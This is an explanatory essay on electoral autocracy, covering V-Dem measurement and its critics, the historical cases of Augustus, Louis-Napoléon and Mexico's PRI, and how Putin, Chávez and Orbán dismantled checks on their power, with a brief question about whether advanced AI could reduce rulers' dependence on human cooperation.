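# AI and the concentration of power in autocracies that keep democratic forms

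## What electoral autocracy is and how it is measured

An electoral autocracy is a regime that holds multiparty elections but lacks the freedoms and fairness that would make them a real check on the ruler. Opposition parties exist, parliament sits and courts hear cases, but voters find it very hard to change the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, found that this was the most common regime type in the world at the end of 2025. About 3.8 billion people, 46% of the world's population, lived under one.

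A ruler who could abolish elections has reasons to do so. Elections cost money, they give opponents a reason to organise, and sometimes the ruler loses, as incumbents did in Nicaragua in 1990, Zambia in 1991 and Kenya in 2002. *Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2010) traces much of the reason rulers hold them anyway to the end of the Cold War. Dictators who had relied on Soviet or American support lost it, Western governments began to tie aid to political reform, and rulers who needed the aid legalised parties and called elections. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania used the proverb "When you see your neighbor being shaved, you should wet your beard" to explain the reasoning.

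This explains why autocracies adopted elections better than it explains why they kept them, since most have kept them even as Western leverage has weakened. Levitsky and Way's *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020) gives two further reasons why elections survive. Many autocrats lack the coercive and organisational capacity to rule without competition, and the alternatives to multiparty elections lack legitimacy almost everywhere. Elections also help rulers who run no risk of losing. In Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War, they gave the regime legitimacy and information and helped it hand out jobs and favours.

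### Types of regime and routes into them

A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature. Saudi Arabia, where the crown passes within one family, is an example. In Thailand, an electoral autocracy, the 2023 election did not settle who would govern. The Move Forward Party won, but in August 2024 the Constitutional Court dissolved it and banned opposition leaders from politics for ten years.

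*Elections Without Democracy* (Levitsky and Way, 2002) introduced the narrower concept of competitive authoritarianism. It covers only regimes where the opposition can compete in earnest and occasionally win, although the incumbent has heavily tilted the playing field. Kenya under Daniel arap Moi was one such regime. Moi said of the level playing field in politics, "you try that and you will be roasted". His party lost power in the 2002 election.

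Two further terms describe how a democracy ends. In an executive coup, a head of government already in office seizes unlimited power all at once. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* gives the example of Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, who closed Congress and suspended the constitution in 1992. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, carried out a similar coup in 2021, then held elections that most parties boycotted. Backsliding is a slower process in which leaders who came to office legally remove the checks on their power one at a time. Poland backslid from 2015 under the Law and Justice party, until the opposition won the 2023 election and began to undo the changes. Hungary went further, and V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, before the country's 2026 election.

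Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, compared six varieties of backsliding and found that the most overt had become less common. Coups whose leaders meant to rule indefinitely have given way to "promissory coups", whose leaders claim to be rescuing democracy and promise elections. Executive coups have given way to "executive aggrandizement", in which an elected government gradually weakens courts, parliament and other checks on its power. Strategic manipulation long before polling day has largely replaced blatant fraud on the day. Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, describe the same decline in coups and executive takeovers since 1990 but call these routes "not yet fully obsolete". Armies have since seized power in Myanmar (2021) and Burkina Faso (2022).

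The shift helps explain why elections survive. Leaders who erode democracy from within came to office through elections, and they draw legitimacy from those elections and from the parliaments and courts that pass and uphold their measures. If they abolished elections, they would give up their own claim to rule.

### Where Levitsky and Way draw the lines

Levitsky and Way place a country by asking two sets of questions, one for each border of their category.

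The lower border separates competitive from full authoritarianism. An election is noncompetitive if the regime regularly excludes major candidates, if repression or legal controls prevent the opposition from campaigning in public, or if fraud is so massive that the official result bears no visible relation to how people voted. If none of these conditions holds, the regime is at least competitive, and the incumbent can't be sure of winning.

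At the upper border, a regime falls short of democracy if the incumbent's abuse of the state violates at least one of three attributes: free elections, broad civil liberties and a reasonably level playing field. Every incumbent has some advantage, so Levitsky and Way call the field uneven only if the government widely abuses state institutions for partisan ends, systematically favours incumbents, and thereby seriously handicaps the opposition's ability to organise and compete. They look in particular at money, media and the law. They assess the playing field separately because much of the tilting happens between elections and breaks no recognised liberty. For example, a government can get a friendly businessman to buy a newspaper without violating press freedom, as it would by closing the paper.

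Ukraine under President Leonid Kuchma, for example, failed the tests for democracy but passed the test for competition. Tax authorities routinely targeted businesses that financed the opposition. The head of the presidential administration, who also owned a popular television station, sent the major channels instructions on how to cover events. Journalists censored themselves for fear of lawsuits. In the 2004 election, fraud accounted for about 10% of the vote, enough to change the result but not enough to make voting meaningless.

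The lines between regime types can be drawn differently. Levitsky and Way counted Botswana among their 35 competitive authoritarian regimes of the early 1990s, because unequal access to money and media made its clean elections unfair. V-Dem rates Botswana as having been a democracy for more than fifty years. The disagreement is over how much weight to give unequal conditions for competition, since nobody disputes the vote counting.

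### How V-Dem arrives at its count

Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, of which 57 were electoral and 35 closed. They also counted 87 democracies, 56 electoral and 31 liberal. In liberal democracies, parliament, courts and the rule of law also constrain the executive. The number of closed autocracies was only 22 in 2019, so rulers do sometimes give up multiparty elections, though most keep them.

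V-Dem bases its numbers on expert judgement. Some 4,200 experts, most of them scholars with first-hand knowledge of the country, answer narrow questions on topics such as media censorship or election violence, rather than rating a country's democracy as a whole. One of the broader questions is whether a national election was free and fair. The scale runs from 0, for an election whose official result had little to do with the will of the people, to 4, for one with only minor and largely unintentional flaws. Typically five or more experts answer each question. A statistical model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is, gives less weight to those who diverge from their colleagues, and produces a score with a margin of error that widens as the experts disagree more.

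V-Dem then combines the scores into indices that run from 0 to 1. The five components of the Electoral Democracy Index are the right to vote, the election of officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. V-Dem multiplies the components to get one figure, adds them to get another, and averages the two. A country that scores zero on any component has a product of zero, so it cannot reach 0.5 overall however well it does on the rest. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties, equality before the law and the constraints that parliament and courts place on the executive.

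The four regime types are defined by thresholds on these scores, so a country near a threshold may be misclassified. Mexico and Indonesia, both counted as electoral autocracies, are close to a threshold. Allowing for this uncertainty, Nord and colleagues put the number of autocracies between 84 and 105. V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not the typology, so the headline count of 92 deserves less trust than the scores it is based on.

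### The United States in 2025

The largest change in the latest V-Dem data is in the United States, whose liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (uncertainty range 0.51 to 0.62). Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly observations since 1789 show a steeper one-year fall. The country dropped from 20th to 51st place among 179. Nord and colleagues reclassified it from a liberal to an electoral democracy, though it is close enough to the threshold that it might still be a liberal one.

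Most of the fall came from weaker constraints on the executive and reduced freedom of expression. The score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, mainly because experts judged Congress unlikely to investigate misconduct by the administration. The election indicators hardly moved because V-Dem rescores them only in election years. The 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair, and the first chance to revise them comes with the November 2026 midterms. This leaves room for disagreement about how to classify the American regime. Nord and colleagues report that Levitsky already considers it some type of authoritarianism, but they still classify it as a democracy in their own typology.

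Pew Research Center compared three evaluations of American democracy, including V-Dem's, and all three fell notably in 2025.

### Whether the experts are too gloomy

If experts have become more pessimistic, their scores could fall even if countries have not become less democratic. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) therefore looks at indicators that need little judgement and finds them stable on the whole. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times; they made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but the number of journalists murdered has fallen since about 2008.

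Little and Meng considered two explanations. Heavy news coverage of backsliding may have made experts judge more harshly, or leaders may have turned to methods that objective measures miss. They grant that both may be true but doubt that subtler methods explain everything, since leaders control the media or the election commission in order to win, and winning shows up in election results. The argument is strong, but if incumbents have become less popular, they could be losing as often as before even though elections are tilted further in their favor.

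Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), members of the V-Dem team, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the objective indicators set too low a standard to detect modern backsliding. On one seven-step scale of legislative competition, the first five steps all describe legislatures where the opposition holds no seats. They also checked whether experts had become more pessimistic in general. Such pessimism should lower scores in most countries at once, but between 2012 and 2022 electoral democracy scores fell clearly in 32 countries, rose in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. It should also lead experts to lower their own earlier ratings, and hardly any had done so. They concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, the statistical model would probably not correct for it.

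In a later experiment, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts' general mood affects how they rate their own countries. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. A random half answered a question about the global trend before one about their own country. On a scale where 0 means substantial decline and 1 substantial improvement, this group rated the trend in their own country at 0.31, against 0.35 for the rest, a gap that chance could easily produce. The same group also rated trends in local restaurants lower (0.63 against 0.71), and that gap was statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts keep their judgments about their own subject separate from their general mood. But changing the order of two questions is a mild treatment for people who are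 mostly pessimists already, so the result makes the bias less likely without ruling it out.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest. V-Dem finds most countries about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Its average across countries has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak. The steeper fall, 30% since 2003, appears only when countries are weighted by population, which gives India great influence. Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, and their data end in 2020 or 2021, so they can't be used to check V-Dem's 2025 score for the United States. The global trend is much more in doubt than the individual cases that provide most of what is known about electoral autocracy.

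### What a ruler needs from other people

Scores and categories describe a regime but do not explain what keeps it in power. Every ruler needs three things from other people: enforcement, revenue and acquiescence. Enforcement comes from the officials, police and soldiers who carry out orders, and revenue comes from workers, firms and taxpayers. Acquiescence depends on what the public believes and what it dares to do.

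Kuchma's rule in Ukraine depended on inspectors willing to audit the opposition's donors, businesses that paid up and stayed out of politics, and viewers who believed the news or at least stayed at home. These kinds of support are also connected. Levitsky and Way write that when Cold War subsidies stopped, states went bankrupt, the favours that bought loyalty ran out, and in many countries the coercive apparatus began to fall apart. Many rulers then had to liberalise or leave power.

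Readers can use these three needs to interpret case histories, formal models and studies of propaganda or surveillance, by asking whose cooperation the ruler required and what happened when it failed. The same questions apply to advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in the work of winning and holding power. If such AI could do the work of officials, soldiers, taxpayers or propagandists, a ruler would need the cooperation of fewer people, so fewer people could bring the ruler down by refusing it. It is an open question whether AI could do this, and for which of the three needs.

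## Early precedents: Augustus, Louis-Napoléon and Mexico's PRI

Long before computers, rulers kept elections and assemblies while taking away their power. Augustus did so in Rome from 27 BC and Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte in France from 1851. In Mexico a single party, best known as the Institutional Revolutionary Party or PRI, did so from 1929 to 2000. Only Mexico clearly fits the modern definition of an electoral autocracy. Rome, for example, had no political parties. But each regime had to decide which institutions to keep, which powers to remove from them, how to pay the people who enforced its orders, and how much to let the public know.

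### Augustus

In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and within weeks a group of senators stabbed him to death. His heir Octavian defeated Caesar's killers and then his own former allies, and by 30 BC he commanded every Roman army. In 27 BC he announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and the people, and the Senate gave him the name Augustus in thanks. In the *Res Gestae*, an account of his career that he left for public display, Augustus wrote that from then on he had no more power than his colleagues in any office.

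That may have been true of each office taken separately, but Augustus held the powers of several at once, and he kept the army. Cassius Dio, writing more than two centuries later, reports in his *Roman History* that Augustus gave the peaceful provinces back to the Senate and kept those he called insecure, among them Gaul, Syria, Egypt and most of Spain. Troops were needed in the insecure provinces, so the division left the senators unarmed, which Dio took to be its real purpose. Augustus asked for his provinces for only ten years and, according to Dio, promised to return them sooner if he pacified them sooner. The Senate renewed the term five times, and he held the provinces until he died.

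In the subtler settlement of 23 BC, Augustus resigned the consulship, the highest office of the Republic, which he had held every year since 31 BC. In exchange, the Senate voted him the powers of two other offices for life. Dio explains that he received a proconsul's military command, which outranked every provincial governor and did not lapse when he entered the city, and the powers of a tribune, an office created to protect ordinary citizens. According to Dio, the tribune's powers let an emperor block the act of any official and put to death without trial anyone who wronged him, even in words. Augustus never became a tribune, and he refused the title of dictator when the Senate and people offered it.

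Once Augustus no longer needed the consulship, he could let other men hold it, which Dio gives as his motive for resigning. His replacement was Lucius Sestius, who had fought for Caesar's assassin Brutus and still kept portraits of him. With the consulship open to others, ambitious senators still had careers to compete for and a reason not to challenge the arrangement.

Elections also continued. According to Dio, the assemblies met to vote but did nothing that displeased Augustus, who nominated some candidates himself and screened the others. In AD 7, after disorder at the elections, he appointed all the magistrates, and from the next year he posted a list of the men he favoured. In AD 14 his successor, Tiberius, moved the election of praetors, the officials ranked just below consuls, from the people to the Senate. Writing about a century later in *The Annals*, Tacitus reports that the people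 merely grumbled and that senators were glad to stop paying for votes.

All this depended on money. Tacitus writes that Augustus won over the soldiers with gifts and the people with cheap grain. By his own figures, Augustus spent 860 million sesterces on land for veterans and 400 million on cash payments at discharge, and gave 400 sesterces each to at least 250,000 people in Rome on three occasions. Egypt was rich, exported grain and would have been a useful base for a rival, so Augustus sent a knight, a man of the rank below senator, to govern it. When the first governor, Cornelius Gallus, put up statues of himself and recorded his deeds on the pyramids, Augustus banned him from the imperial provinces. The Senate then voted to exile Gallus and give his property to Augustus, and Gallus killed himself.

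Gifts from Augustus's own fortune were an unreliable way to pay an army. By AD 5 soldiers were refusing to serve beyond their term because the rewards were so poor, so the state promised 12,000 sesterces to each legionary after twenty years and 20,000 to each member of the Praetorian Guard after sixteen. In AD 6 Augustus set up a military treasury to pay these sums. He put in 170 million sesterces of his own and then funded it with a 5% tax on inheritances, exempting close relatives and the very poor. Senators hated the new tax, so he asked each to propose an alternative in writing, rejected every proposal and imposed the tax he had wanted. This gave his successors a regular source of funding for the army, but it also made them depend on taxpayers.

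The public meanwhile learned less about how it was governed. Dio writes that under the Republic all business came before the Senate and people, so many writers recorded it and readers could compare their accounts. Under the emperors, he says, officials conducted more business in secret, and people distrusted what officials published because nobody could check it. Dio admits that his own history has this problem. Augustus still needed to know what the public thought. He published some draft laws in advance to find out what people disliked, and he discussed others with a council that included fifteen senators chosen by lot.

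The arrangement came under strain as soon as Augustus died in AD 14. Legions on the Danube frontier and the Rhine mutinied over low pay and decades-long service. Tiberius sent his son Drusus to the Danube legions, where he told the soldiers that their demands needed the Senate's approval. They jeered and asked why the Senate had to be consulted about pay when nobody consulted it about battles or executions. Tacitus has the Rhine legions boast that emperors took power in the army's name. Drusus had the ringleaders killed and the monarchy survived, but the soldiers had seen that it depended on them. Historians usually date the end of the system that Augustus founded to the late third century, and no later emperor restored the Republic.

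### Louis-Napoléon

Louis-Napoléon, a nephew of Napoleon I, won the French presidency by popular vote in 1848. The constitution barred him from serving a second consecutive term, and the National Assembly failed to change it. On 2 December 1851 his troops occupied Paris, police arrested leading deputies and he dissolved the Assembly. He presented this executive coup as a rescue of democracy, because the Assembly had taken the vote away from about a third of the electorate the year before. He restored the vote to all adult men and then asked them to approve the coup.

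He held two plebiscites within a year of the coup and another near the end of his reign.

| Date | Question | Yes | No | Share voting yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1851 | Keep him in power and let him draft a constitution | 7,481,231 | 647,292 | 92% | 82% |
| November 1852 | Make him emperor | 7,824,189 | 253,145 | 97% | 80% |
| May 1870 | Approve the liberal reforms made since 1860 | 7,350,142 | 1,538,825 | 83% | 81% |

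These numbers are poor measures of support. The authorities printed only "yes" ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote "no" had to bring his own, and soldiers did not vote in secret in 1851. The trend is more informative because the rule about ballots stayed the same. Six times as many men voted "no" in 1870 as in 1852. The 1870 question was also loaded, since a voter who liked the reforms but wanted a republic could not express both views.

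Louis-Napoléon's constitution of January 1852 kept an elected lower house. Deputies could vote on laws and taxes but could not propose laws, and ministers answered only to the head of state. Opponents could stand for election, but the prefects, who ran each department of France for the government, named an official candidate in each district. They printed his posters on the white paper reserved for state notices and told mayors, whom the government also appointed, to bring out the vote. Only a handful of opponents won seats in the 1850s.

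Louis-Napoléon's press rules of February 1852 required political newspapers to get the government's permission to publish and to deposit a large sum as security. No censor read the papers beforehand. If an article displeased officials, they sent the paper a warning, and after two warnings the government could suspend it. Since the owner could lose the whole business, editors cut risky articles themselves, and the state needed far fewer censors than reading every page in advance would have required.

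The state paid its soldiers, police and prefects from ordinary taxes and borrowing. Napoleon III, as he called himself from December 1852, therefore depended on people with money, and by 1860 he had annoyed many of them. Catholics disliked his policy in Italy, and manufacturers disliked his free-trade treaty with Britain. He began to make concessions. From 1860 deputies could debate and reply to his annual speech, and newspapers could print their debates in full. The lower house then gained more control over the budget, and in 1868 a law abolished the press warnings. In the 1869 election opposition candidates won more than 3 million votes, and government candidates won about 4.4 million.

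It is impossible to say whether the regime could have kept loosening its control without losing power, because a war intervened. In July 1870 France declared war on Prussia, and on 2 September the emperor surrendered at Sedan with an entire army. Two days later a crowd entered the parliament building in Paris and republican deputies proclaimed a republic. More than 7 million men had voted "yes" four months earlier, but hardly anyone came out to defend the empire once its army was gone.

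### How the PRI ruled Mexico

Mexico's ruling party began as a response to a succession crisis. In July 1928 an assassin killed the president-elect, Álvaro Obregón, and the outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, could not legally stay on. Calles founded a party in 1929 to unite the generals and regional bosses who had emerged from the Mexican Revolution, and he dominated the country through a series of weaker presidents until 1934. The party took the name PRI in 1946. It won every presidential election until 2000, every governorship until 1989 and a majority in Congress until 1997, according to the political scientist Kenneth Greene's *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007). In the 1949 legislative election it won 142 of 147 seats.

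The PRI kept regular elections, a Congress and a strict limit of one six-year term for each president. In practice the outgoing president chose the party's next candidate and then left office. The term limit helped the regime last because each new president handed out thousands of posts, so politicians who had lost out under one president could hope to do better under the next and had little reason to rebel. Augustus had held his powers personally, but in Mexico they belonged to the presidency and the party, and no president could keep them after his term.

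The PRI used public resources to win elections, and *Creating Competition* (Greene, 2007) describes five ways it did so. The party could divert money from state-owned firms and from secret lines in the budget. It also gave government jobs to supporters, collected kickbacks from businesses that needed state protection, and used public offices, vehicles and employees in its campaigns. Officials could hardly object, because they owed their jobs to the party or to unions tied to it. Mexico began to build a professional civil service only after the PRI had lost the presidency.

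The PRI usually used force only as a last resort. Greene quotes a description of its method as "two carrots, then a stick". But when the party did use force, it could be brutal. The government massacred student protesters in 1968 and hunted down left-wing groups in the 1970s, and the public did not learn the full extent of the torture and disappearances until after 2000.

The public knew so little partly because a state company, PIPSA, had a monopoly on newsprint from 1935. It sold newsprint cheaply and on credit, which most publishers welcomed, but a newspaper that offended the government risked having PIPSA call in its debts or stop its deliveries. This was an early form of media capture, in which a government controls news outlets by economic means instead of open censorship.

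### Why the PRI lost

Economic failure alone did not bring the PRI down. A debt crisis in 1982 led to the worst slump since the Great Depression, yet the party kept the presidency for another 18 years. In 1994, 43% of the voters who judged its economic record most harshly still planned to vote for it. Greene argues that these voters lacked an acceptable alternative because of who had joined the opposition.

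In his model, a politician who wants to hold office compares the parties by working out, for each one,

$$p\,[\,s\,u(o) + u(e)\,] - c$$

Here $p$ is the party's chance of winning, $s$ is the politician's chance of getting its nomination and $u(o)$ is the value of holding office. The term $u(e)$ is the satisfaction of campaigning for policies one believes in, which shrinks with the square of the distance between the politician's views and the party's. The last term, $c$, is the personal harm from joining, which may include lost income or police harassment. When the ruling party has nearly all the money, an opposition party has a low $p$ and a high $c$, so only people who strongly dislike the government's policies join it. They then set the party's programme, which puts off the moderate voters the party needs to win.

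In Greene's model, a ruling party also has a reason to limit repression. When joining the opposition carries the heaviest burden he considers, no office-seeker joins until the opposition's chance of winning reaches about 48%, so there may be no opposition party. Something like this happened in 1976, when neither the left nor the right took part in the election. Running unopposed embarrassed the PRI, and in 1977 it changed the electoral law and eased repression to bring its opponents back.

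Greene argues that the PRI was defeated because privatisation took away its resources. State firms produced 22.3% of Mexico's GDP in 1983 and only 5.5% in 2000. To test this explanation, he and his team surveyed leaders and activists of the three main parties in 1999, collecting 1,470 responses. He matched each opposition member with the size of the state sector in the year that person joined. As his model predicts, office-seekers who joined when the state sector was large held more extreme economic views than those who joined later. These early joiners were further left in the Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) and further right in the National Action Party (PAN).

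The result fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Greene's statistical models explain only about a tenth of the variation in people's views, and the data leave out people who had left politics before 1999. The bigger problem is that the state sector shrank steadily from 1983, so anything else that changed steadily over the same period could produce the same pattern. Greene controls for economic growth and income, but not for changes in electoral law.

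The main rival explanation for the PRI's defeat is electoral reform. In 1987 left-wing members who opposed privatisation and free trade broke away from the PRI, and the next year their candidate, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, ran for president. The government's computer system for reporting results went down on election night, and the official count then gave the PRI just over half the vote. Many Mexicans believed Cárdenas had won. Under pressure to make elections credible, the government created a Federal Electoral Institute in 1990. A reform in 1996 made the institute independent and gave opposition parties generous public funding. On this account, the PRI lost because honest officials finally counted the votes and its rivals could afford to campaign. The timing fits well, since the party lost its majority in Congress in 1997, in the first national election under the new rules.

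Greene accepts that the reforms mattered. The PRI's share of all campaign spending fell from 72% in 1994 to 38% in 2000, and he attributes this partly to the new public funding. But he thinks the party accepted such a system because it could no longer take enough from the state. The disagreement is therefore about whether the PRI would have conceded the 1996 reform if its state firms had still been intact. The party did make concessions in the 1977 reform, when the state sector was large, but they were much smaller.

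The 2000 campaign partly supports the rival account. The PRI could still draw on Pemex, the state-owned oil company, and 500 million pesos of Pemex money went to its presidential candidate. He lost anyway, to Vicente Fox of the PAN, and the electoral institute later fined the party more than 1 billion pesos. But *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance* (Greene, 2010) found the same link between privatisation and defeat in election results across countries, and Mexico's electoral law cannot explain defeats elsewhere. Privatisation probably better explains how the opposition became electable, while the reforms better explain why the PRI could not stop it from winning.

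### Rulers who did not last

These regimes are well known because they lasted. They show that a ruler can keep elections and assemblies for decades without digital technology, but they do not show that their methods caused their survival, because other rulers may have used the same methods and fallen quickly. Caesar, for example, also kept the Senate and the consuls and rewarded his soldiers, but he fell quickly. Augustus may have outlasted him because he refused the title of dictator, but Tacitus gives another reason, which is that the boldest of Augustus's opponents had already died in battle or in the purges of the civil wars. Augustus also lived to be 75, and by then few Romans could remember the Republic.

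Greene's work comes closest to a proper sample. He counts sixteen countries where one party governed continuously for at least twenty years or four elections while opponents could compete. By 2007 that dominance had ended in twelve of them. Of the other four, the ruling parties in Luxembourg, Malaysia and Botswana have since spent time in opposition, and only Singapore's has governed throughout. But about half of the sixteen countries were democracies, such as Sweden and Japan, and the list includes only parties that had already lasted for years. It therefore shows that even entrenched ruling parties usually lose eventually, but it can't be used to estimate how many parties tried to dominate as the PRI did and failed in their first decade.

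## How elected leaders removed checks in Russia, Venezuela and Hungary

The PRI developed in a country with no working democracy to dismantle. Vladimir Putin, Hugo Chávez and Viktor Orbán each won a contested election and took over a state with private television, an organised opposition and officials they did not control. All three kept holding elections. They differed in what they attacked first, mainly because each began with different powers and opponents.

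### Russia from 2000

Boris Yeltsin resigned on the last day of 1999 and left his prime minister, Putin, as acting president. Putin won the election of March 2000 with 53% of the vote. The constitution already gave him a strong presidency, because Yeltsin had drafted it in 1993 after sending tanks against parliament. But businessmen known as oligarchs, who had bought state companies cheaply in the 1990s, controlled two of the three main television channels. Elected governors ran the regions, sat in the upper house of parliament and often ignored federal law.

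Putin's government targeted television first. NTV, which belonged to Vladimir Gusinsky, had criticised the war in Chechnya and favoured Putin's rivals in the parliamentary election of December 1999. Economists have since estimated its effect on the vote by comparing areas that received its signal with areas that didn't. Four days after Putin's inauguration in May 2000, armed police raided Gusinsky's company. In June prosecutors jailed him for three days on a fraud charge. In July he agreed to sell the company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas firm, and the press minister signed an annex to the agreement promising that prosecutors would drop the case. Gazprom took over NTV in April 2001. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the state had used Gusinsky's detention to bargain for the business.

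Boris Berezovsky, who controlled the channel ORT although the state owned 51% of it, had helped Putin win power. They fell out after ORT criticised Putin's handling of the sinking of the submarine Kursk in August 2000, and Berezovsky gave up his shares and went into exile. Many of NTV's journalists moved to his smaller channel, TV-6. A minority shareholder then persuaded a court to liquidate TV-6, and it went off the air in January 2002. The government could describe each of these events as a commercial dispute, and Gusinsky's company did owe Gazprom a great deal of money.

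Russia's regional governors lost their independence in two stages. In 2000 Putin placed an envoy over each of seven groups of regions. Parliament also passed his laws replacing the governors in the upper house with appointed delegates and giving him a way to dismiss governors who broke federal law. In September 2004 terrorists seized a school in Beslan, and more than 330 people died. Putin responded by proposing to end the direct election of governors, and from 2005 he nominated them himself, subject to approval by regional parliaments. Governors then had good reason to deliver votes for his party, because they owed him their jobs.

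### Khodorkovsky and Yukos

By several accounts, Putin told leading businessmen in July 2000 that he would leave their privatised companies alone if they stayed out of politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest man in Russia, still financed two liberal parties, Yabloko and the Union of Right Forces. His company, Yukos, pumped about a fifth of the country's oil. In February 2003, at a televised meeting in the Kremlin, he complained to Putin about corruption and questioned a purchase by Rosneft, the state oil company.

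Police arrested Khodorkovsky on 25 October 2003, six weeks before a parliamentary election. Both liberal parties won less than the 5% of the vote needed for list seats, and United Russia, the party that backed Putin, ended up with about two thirds of the seats. The tax authorities then billed Yukos for more than $20 billion in back taxes and penalties. To collect the money, the state auctioned the company's main production unit in December 2004. An unknown firm bought it for about $9 billion, and within days Rosneft bought that firm. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison before Putin pardoned him in 2013.

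International tribunals have disagreed about the motive. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2011 that Russia had applied some penalties retroactively and had enforced the debt too hastily, but it did not find proof of a political purpose. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that the state had set out to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. Yukos had avoided tax through shell companies in low-tax regions, but so had its competitor Sibneft. Sibneft's owner stayed on good terms with the Kremlin and sold the company to Gazprom in 2005 for about $13 billion.

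The oligarchs had financed Yeltsin's re-election in 1996, and many observers thought that they ran the state. Within four years of taking office, Putin had driven two of them abroad and jailed a third. Whatever the motive, other owners learned that they could spend their wealth on politics only with his consent, because that wealth depended on prosecutors, tax inspectors and judges who answered to him. Putin still needed business to produce oil and pay taxes, but he did not depend on any one owner.

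Changes to Russia's electoral law came last. A 2005 law raised the threshold for parties to enter parliament from 5% to 7% and abolished the single-member districts in which independents could win.

### Venezuela from 1999

Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote. His allies held only about a third of Congress, so he bypassed it. On the day he took office, in February 1999, he called a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution. The existing constitution did not provide for such an assembly, but the Supreme Court had ruled the month before that voters could be asked whether they wanted one.

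Chávez also set the rules for electing the constituent assembly. Voters chose individual candidates in large districts instead of party lists, so a disciplined majority could take almost every seat. His movement handed out cards telling supporters whom to vote for. His side won 95% of the seats with 60% of the vote, as the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele notes in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018).

In August 1999 the assembly declared an emergency in the judiciary and gave a commission the power to dismiss judges. The Supreme Court accepted this, and its president resigned, saying that the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered. Voters approved the new constitution in December. It strengthened the president's powers, lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, allowed immediate re-election and abolished the Senate. The assembly then closed Congress and appointed a new supreme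 tribunal, a new electoral council and a new attorney general.

Even this tribunal was not always loyal to Chávez. In 2002 military officers removed him from power for two days, and that August the tribunal dismissed charges against four officers accused of leading the coup. In 2004 his narrow majority in the legislature enlarged the tribunal from 20 judges to 32 and allowed a simple majority of legislators to choose them. The majority then filled the twelve new seats and five vacant ones with sympathisers. Chávez had already gained control of the oil revenue by dismissing about 18,000 employees of the state oil company after a strike in the winter of 2002–03. His supporters also turned the signatures on a petition for his recall into a searchable database of opponents, the Maisanta list.

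The big private television channels had openly supported the coup, and Chávez waited for their licences to expire. In May 2007 the government declined to renew the licence of RCTV, the country's oldest private channel, and gave its frequency to a new state broadcaster. It renewed the licence of Venevisión, which had also supported the coup but had since toned down its political coverage. This contrast makes it hard to believe the official explanation that the state merely wanted the frequency for public service. In 2015 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that the government had punished RCTV for its editorial line.

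In 2009 a Venezuelan referendum abolished term limits, and a new electoral law increased the advantage of the largest party. The next year Chávez's party won just under 60% of the seats with about 48% of the vote. The same law helped the opposition in December 2015, when it won two thirds of the legislature under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. Control of the judges mattered most after this defeat. The outgoing legislature hurriedly appointed thirteen more judges to the supreme tribunal. Over the following months the tribunal suspended several opposition deputies, held the legislature in contempt and voided its laws, and in 2024 it certified Maduro's disputed re-election.

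### Hungary from 2010

Orbán had an easier start. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 68% of the seats with 53% of the vote, under rules that earlier governments had written. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, which could amend the constitution with a single two-thirds vote. Orbán therefore did not need a constituent assembly and could make almost anything he wanted lawful.

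Hungary's Constitutional Court was the main institution able to stop Viktor Orbán. When it struck down a retroactive tax in 2010, parliament took away most of its power to review tax and budget laws. In 2011 parliament increased the number of judges from 11 to 15, which let Fidesz appoint more of them, and also made the court hear complaints from individuals. Scheppele points out that Turkey's government had made the same two changes a year earlier. Critics could not easily tell whether a government was packing a court or giving it enough judges for its new workload. Even so, Fidesz took three years to capture the court.

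Hungary's new constitution, which took effect in January 2012, passed with the votes of the governing parties alone, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 6 April 2014* (2014), the final report of the international monitors who observed the next election. Hungarian law required the government to consult the public on its bills, but individual members of parliament introduced the bills in this case, so the requirement did not apply. The monitors also report that the constitution included provisions the Constitutional Court had earlier found unconstitutional, and that it repealed the court's previous rulings.

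To gain influence over the ordinary courts, Hungary's parliament lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Senior judges held the leading positions, so the change opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies, according to Scheppele. In November 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had unlawfully discriminated by age. Hungary then offered to let the judges return, but replacements had already taken many of the leadership posts and kept them.

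Fidesz also appointed people whose terms would outlast an election defeat. Parliament now elected members of the National Election Commission for nine years instead of four, and they would stay on if a future parliament could not reach the two-thirds majority needed to replace them. Each party with a national list, including opposition parties, could add a temporary member with full voting rights, but OSCE/ODIHR observed that members increasingly voted according to party interest.

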